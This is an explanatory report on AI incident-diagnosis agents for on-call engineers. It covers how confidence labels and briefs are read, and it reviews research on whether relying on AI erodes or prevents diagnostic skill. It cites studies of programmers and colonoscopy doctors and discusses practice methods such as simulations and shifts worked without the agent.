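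Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers offset this habit by overstating the high calibrated probabilities. For an incident brief, that would mean printing a higher number than the evidence supports, which the ARGUS engineers wanted to rule out. Also, the experiment measured how closely people followed the forecasts, and engineers gain nothing by following a wrong diagnosis more closely.

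People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. Participants found out whether they were right immediately after each of 50 attempts. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten attempts to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants didn't learn the pattern.

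On-call engineers have much less chance to learn how accurate each label is. Someone who handles 12 incidents a month would need over four months to see 50 diagnoses, and the agent might change in that time. They may also not learn the true cause until days later, if at all. A company could measure accuracy for them by grouping past diagnoses by label and publishing how many in each group were right. But it would need about 450 verified diagnoses in a group to estimate an accuracy near 95% to within two percentage points.

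Knowing that a diagnosis is doubtful helps only if the engineer can find out more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Engineers can run another query, but a newcomer who doesn't know which query to run is in a similar position to the people in the experiment.

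The confidence score may also matter less than the evidence shown with it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI reported high certainty, though by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

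### Reading a brief under stress

A label can't help engineers decide when to check if they don't read it or can't find the reason for it. Four of the ARGUS engineers found the brief too dense, and some of them complained that the explanation below the root cause repeated it in different words. The other two engineers either read these briefs very often or saw them only after the incident.

Repeating a diagnosis wastes engineers' time and may also make them too confident in it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Engineers would probably lose nothing if the second version of the diagnosis were cut.

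The engineer who habitually scrolled down to the summary was looking for a table of key findings, and then returned to the top of the brief. The short opening summary that engineers asked for would suit that habit, but if it gave only the root cause and a "Very High" confidence label, many engineers might read no further. Its second sentence could state the most important thing the agent couldn't confirm.

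Because the Evidence Coverage block is collapsed, engineers see the label without the full reason for it. "High" looks the same whether Kubernetes has refused an irrelevant storage lookup or four requests about the machine at the centre of the incident. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) describes a similar limitation in AI agents, where a single confidence number could indicate that something was wrong but not what kind of problem it was. An engineer needs to know the kind of problem to choose a check.

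Collapsing the block does little harm when the label is "Very High", because the rule gives that label only if there were no failed queries to list. When a failed query lowers the label, the software could open the block automatically or show one line from it beside the label, such as "Could not read the machine's status: permission denied". The engineer would then know which missing information to look for first.

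## Do junior engineers lose diagnostic skill or gain it?

Junior engineers can handle more incidents with an AI diagnosis than without one, but they may learn less from them. In the most closely related experiments, people who let an AI reason for them tended to do worse on later tests, taken without the AI, than people who used it to understand the problem. No published study seems to have followed junior site reliability engineers long enough to show how their on-call skills change.

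The worry that automation erodes diagnostic skill is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial operators who watch an automatic controller and take over when it fails. She argued that automation leaves them responsible for finding faults but removes the everyday work that taught them how.

*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies this to on-call work. Kalache, a former LinkedIn SRE who now works at the incident management company Rootly, predicts that AI will shorten most incidents but complex ones will take much longer because responders will be out of practice. Reed draws the same lesson from Bainbridge and worries most about junior engineers who consult the AI instead of building their own mental model of the system.

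### The deskilling argument, step by step

#### Routine incidents teach diagnosis

Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. She says operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practising won't understand or remember much of it. Palcuie similarly attributes senior responders' skill to bad experiences with past incidents, not to greater intelligence. He spent his first three months at Anthropic as the only person on call for the system that serves Claude, and calls this a fast and effective but very stressful way to learn.

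Not every routine incident teaches much, though. Restarting the same service for the tenth time gives an engineer little practice at diagnosis. Bainbridge cites research showing that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare operators for unknown ones. The three faults behind the replica alert would be better practice, because the engineer has to tell them apart, but only if someone later confirms the cause. Some engineers also have little practice to lose. Four of the six engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed handled fewer than five incidents a month.

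#### AI takes the routine incidents

Elizabeth (2026) describes a three-tier scheme from PagerDuty in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the observability company SigNoz. Software resolves known problems by itself, recommends actions for partly understood ones, and only supplies context for novel ones, where people lead the response. Elizabeth asks where engineers would develop the intuition for novel incidents if those were the only ones they saw.

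Most agents still only give advice, so engineers keep getting paged for routine problems. But approving a correct diagnosis gives them little practice at diagnosis. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and suggests the rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. Bainbridge thought that operators who followed a computer's advice would get no practice in thinking for themselves.

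AI can also take over the work that engineers learn from after an incident. Palcuie used to have less experienced engineers write the postmortem, a report on what went wrong, so that they would learn how the parts of the system fit together. Claude now writes the first draft. Palcuie insists that people review it, but a reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the incident from scratch.

However, engineers may not handle fewer incidents. InfoQ points out that the number of incidents depends on how many changes a company makes and how likely each one is to cause a failure. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a month, AI coding tools quadruple that to 400, and an agent resolves 300 of them without help. Engineers would still handle 100, but few would be easy enough for a beginner.

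#### The remaining incidents are harder

According to what InfoQ calls the Leftover Principle, automation leaves people with the unusual and ambiguous problems. But an incident that is hard for an agent may be easy for a person. An engineer with access to the Amazon account could have looked up the clean-up rule that ARGUS missed. Palcuie recognises the lost cache that Claude keeps mistaking for heavy traffic. A junior engineer could learn a lot from incidents like these.

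The remaining incidents could also be harder because the engineer joins late. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to decide with very little information. When Google's AI Operator gives up on an incident, it posts its whole investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start again, but the engineer still has to absorb it during an outage.

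#### Checking the AI takes the same skill

Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be impossible. If a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person watching it can only decide whether its choices seem acceptable. An on-call engineer is in a similar position when checking a diagnosis they could not have made.

Some checks need little experience, such as looking up an image tag in a registry. It is harder to think of another cause that would produce the same evidence. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) cites research in which people debugging rarely came up with more than a few hypotheses, and programmers succeeded more often when someone gave them a list of possible causes. An agent that lists rival causes, as JustDiag does, could therefore help junior engineers with checks they couldn't have designed themselves, though they would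 still depend on the agent to include the right cause.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced engineers may lose diagnostic skill, which writers usually call deskilling, while beginners may never acquire it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators now use the term never-skilling for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never develop the skill. It treats this as a risk to a person's development as well as to their performance.

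The two problems would show up at different times. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. An on-call team could likewise perform well for years because its senior members learned to diagnose incidents before they had AI. The company might not discover that nobody else had learned those skills until the senior engineers left.

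Researchers can detect deskilling, the loss of a skill, by comparing experienced people's unaided work before and after they start using AI. To detect never-skilling, where someone never acquires the skill, they have to compare beginners who train with AI and beginners who train without it. A refresher course might restore a neglected skill, but a junior engineer who never had it needs much more practice.

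### Google's reply

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. Reed mentions compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can run. Few programmers can still write those instructions in assembly language, and most never have to.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly consider it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills in incident response when manual work can't keep up with the growth in software. They want engineers to design guardrails, collect verified answers for testing agents, and govern how agents behave.

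The comparison with compilers doesn't fully work, because AI Operator hands incidents it can't solve to a person, while programmers don't have to finish a compiler's translations by hand. Google's plan therefore depends on having some engineers who can diagnose those incidents.

Some of the new work also takes diagnostic experience. An expert who verifies the right answer for a past incident has to judge what caused it and which mitigation worked, which is diagnosis with more time. Limiting how many servers an agent may restart per hour doesn't require skill at finding root causes. Google also guides AI Operator's reasoning with examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents. If people stopped investigating, there would be no human examples for new kinds of fault. Google could use agents' own investigations instead, but someone would have to confirm that those were right.

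This verification work might be good training. A junior engineer could work through many past incidents, commit to a cause for each, and compare it with an expert's answer, with no users waiting for a fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't propose this use, and no one seems to have tested it.

Google's argument is strongest for skills such as remembering the commands that drain traffic or restart a job. An engineer could forget those commands and still be good at working out why a service is failing. The argument gives much less reason to accept losing the ability to diagnose failures.

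### What newcomers gain from a diagnosis

Some evidence that AI helps less experienced people comes from an engineer who had joined the ARGUS team three months earlier. The engineer told Senja and colleagues that a brief about out-of-sync data in NATS, a messaging system completely new to the engineer, gave enough background to understand the misconfiguration and identify the next step. A senior engineer said that ARGUS added little when they already recognised an alert.

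The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on NATS incidents and two to five on routine Kubernetes ones, which follows the same pattern, but Senja and colleagues didn't time anyone. They conclude that ARGUS helps most at the edge of a team's expertise, and that companies should value it more for filling gaps in specialist knowledge than for speeding up their best responders.

The NATS brief drew on a background file about how the messaging system behaves when healthy and unhealthy. Participants credited this file for the quality of the diagnosis, so part of the newcomer's gain came from knowledge that people had already written down and the agent delivered at the right moment.

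However, the newcomer to the company had 15 years' experience in the industry and presumably already knew how to investigate a fault. The interview suggests that an agent can give a skilled engineer knowledge of an unfamiliar system, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can teach a junior engineer to diagnose faults.

#### Why better performance isn't evidence of learning

In this invented example, two groups of newcomers each take 50 minutes on average to diagnose an incident. One group then works with an agent for six months while the other works without it. Afterward, both groups diagnose a new fault alone.

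| | At the start, alone | During the six months | At the end, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the agent | 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Trained without it | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |

The newcomers with the agent were faster for the whole six months. They did learn, but less than the other group, and they would be slower if the agent failed. A company that recorded only how long incidents took would see just the middle column and conclude that the agent was the better way to train people.

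*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI improved people's writing and data analysis, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without AI again. A study of learning therefore has to test people without AI before and after training, and compare them with people who trained without it.

### An experiment with programmers

Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment that most closely resembles an engineer learning an unfamiliar system on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

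The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the researchers put at 17%. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

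The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to diagnosing an incident. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

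| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
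| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers. Even so, the lowest scores came from people who had the AI do their debugging, which is roughly what an on-call engineer does when an agent investigates an alert. The researchers expect people to learn even less from agents that work without being asked questions, because writing a question makes people think about the problem. An incident agent usually posts its diagnosis before the engineer asks anything.

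Elizabeth argues that people don't notice their skills fading because AI makes them feel productive. This experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since people in the AI group rated their own learning lower than the others did. They may have known they were learning less and accepted it in order to finish.

Most of the participants weren't junior. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience, and only four had three years or less. They were new to the library, much as an experienced engineer who joins a company is new to its systems. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show what they would have remembered a month later or whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin works, and a company that sells AI models has no obvious interest in finding that AI impairs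 learning.

### Doctors before and after AI

Evidence that experts lose skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Researchers can measure how often doctors find growths without the software, both before and after they get used to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and chance would not easily explain a fall that large.

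This result doesn't prove that the doctors got worse because they had stopped using the skill, although Elizabeth cites it as proof. The researchers looked back at existing records and had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The study was also the only direct evidence of deskilling that the review found.

A newer trial didn't find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

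| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better while they had AI. Afterwards, they still did somewhat better than before AI, mostly because their patients had changed. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for that, the odds of finding a growth were only 3% higher than before AI, with a margin of error from 21% lower to 34% higher. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

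The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Polish study estimated a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding a growth, while the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of around 15% to 20% would fit both, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Experienced doctors may therefore lose some skill, but less than the Polish headline figure suggests.

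The Norwegian trial can't show whether AI held beginners back, because it had no comparison group of beginners who never used AI. On average, about 17 months passed between the less experienced doctors' first and last stages, and they might have improved over that time without AI. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

Spotting a growth is also a different skill from diagnosing an incident. The doctor looks at the images whether or not the software marks anything, and so keeps practising. An engineer who reads a finished brief may not look at the telemetry, which could make the loss of skill worse.

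### Other studies of learning with AI

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that tested people on logic puzzles without AI at the start and end, and let them ask AI for help in between. People improved less when the help replaced their own reasoning. However, they chose how much help to request, so weaker solvers may have both asked for more and learned more slowly.

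Hu and Ash studied debugging more directly, looking at how their engineering students worked with chatbots. In an exam, the students had 30 minutes to find the fault in a broken circuit and could use a chatbot. The chatbots often made sensible suggestions in an unjustifiably confident tone, and a weak grasp of basic concepts hindered the students. These findings match the worry about junior engineers checking AI diagnoses, but the researchers did not study whether the students became better at debugging.

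Interviews suggest that AI also changes what juniors learn from their colleagues. Most of the 13 junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Twelve said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, but still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. A junior on-call engineer might similarly stop asking what an error message means and instead ask why the system is built the way it is, which could be a better use of a senior engineer's time.

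The longest record comes from competitive programming, where *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice more strongly showed a pattern the paper associates with AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of those who had qualified for two elite contests. The researchers suggest that the contests select for people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. They inferred this from practice records, and people who were improving slowly for other reasons might have turned to AI.

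No comparable record of junior SREs seems to exist. Senja and colleagues interviewed each engineer once and didn't follow up. Kalache, Reed and Palcuie base their predictions on long experience of incidents, but none reports measuring anyone's diagnostic skill over time.

### How engineers could keep practising

#### Simulated incidents

Bainbridge, Kalache and Reed all recommend simulation. Kalache compares incident response with flying, where engine failures are so rare that a pilot may spend a whole career without one. US rules therefore require airline captains to complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. Rootly has partnered with Uptime Labs on simulations in which an engineer leads the response to an outage at an online shop, while language models play the chief executive and customer support.

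This idea is sensible but has little direct evidence behind it. Kalache reports no results from the simulations and works for a company with an interest in them. Kalache also co-founded a software school and added exercises in repairing broken infrastructure after Dropbox complained that the school's graduates were too inexperienced at troubleshooting. Kalache doesn't say whether later graduates did better.

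According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough for learning how a process normally behaves, and still pictures can teach some kinds of fault detection. If people have to recognise a fault from changes over time, the simulator has to show those changes. Screenshots might therefore be enough for an exercise about a missing image tag, but not for one about a lost cache. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

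The replica alert would suit this kind of training. A company could plant one of the three faults that can cause it in a test cluster, hide the AI's brief, and ask a junior engineer to find evidence that tells the possible causes apart. Testing the engineer on a different alert a month later would show whether they had learned a strategy or only memorised the answers.

#### Guessing before reading the diagnosis

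The experiments on deciding before seeing the AI's answer measured how much people relied on it, not what they learned. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes the best support for learning this way, a trial of an AI tutor that had students complete the reasoning themselves instead of giving them the answer. They learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. But the researchers tested them straight after the lessons, so it isn't clear how well they would have done later without the tutor.

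Writing down a likely cause before opening the brief also makes an engineer do some reasoning, and it takes only a few seconds on a familiar service. The engineer should then compare the guess with the cause the team eventually confirms. Otherwise, a junior engineer who correctly suspects a lost cache, then reads in the brief that the service needs more servers, could learn the agent's mistake.

#### Asking the agent to explain

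Junior engineers could also ask the agent which signals it examined and why it rejected other causes. Kalache thinks this helps but can't replace practice, just as watching Serena Williams doesn't teach someone to play tennis. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who asked the AI to both write and explain code did well on the quiz, but there were only five of them. Some junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* set themselves a similar rule, and one refused to use any function without understanding the reason for it. Such a rule is easier to follow when writing code than during an outage, so an on-call engineer may have to ask the agent these questions the next morning.

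#### Working without the agent

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For on-call engineers, this would mean turning the agent off at set times. This is the most realistic practice available, but incidents handled without the AI's hypothesis would last about 11% longer for users if Google's 10% reduction in mean time to mitigate applied everywhere. An engineer who handled four incidents a month and worked unaided one week in four would also get only about one practice incident a month.

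A company could reduce the harm by limiting unaided work to routine alerts on less important services. This would add only two to five minutes per incident, by the ARGUS engineers' estimates. The agent could still investigate in the background and show its diagnosis if the engineer got stuck or the incident got worse.

No trial seems to have tested whether shifts without AI preserve diagnostic skill, and people may use it anyway. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the participants used AI even after being warned that it was strictly forbidden. They were online workers paid to finish a task, and engineers who care about their skills may behave differently. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.
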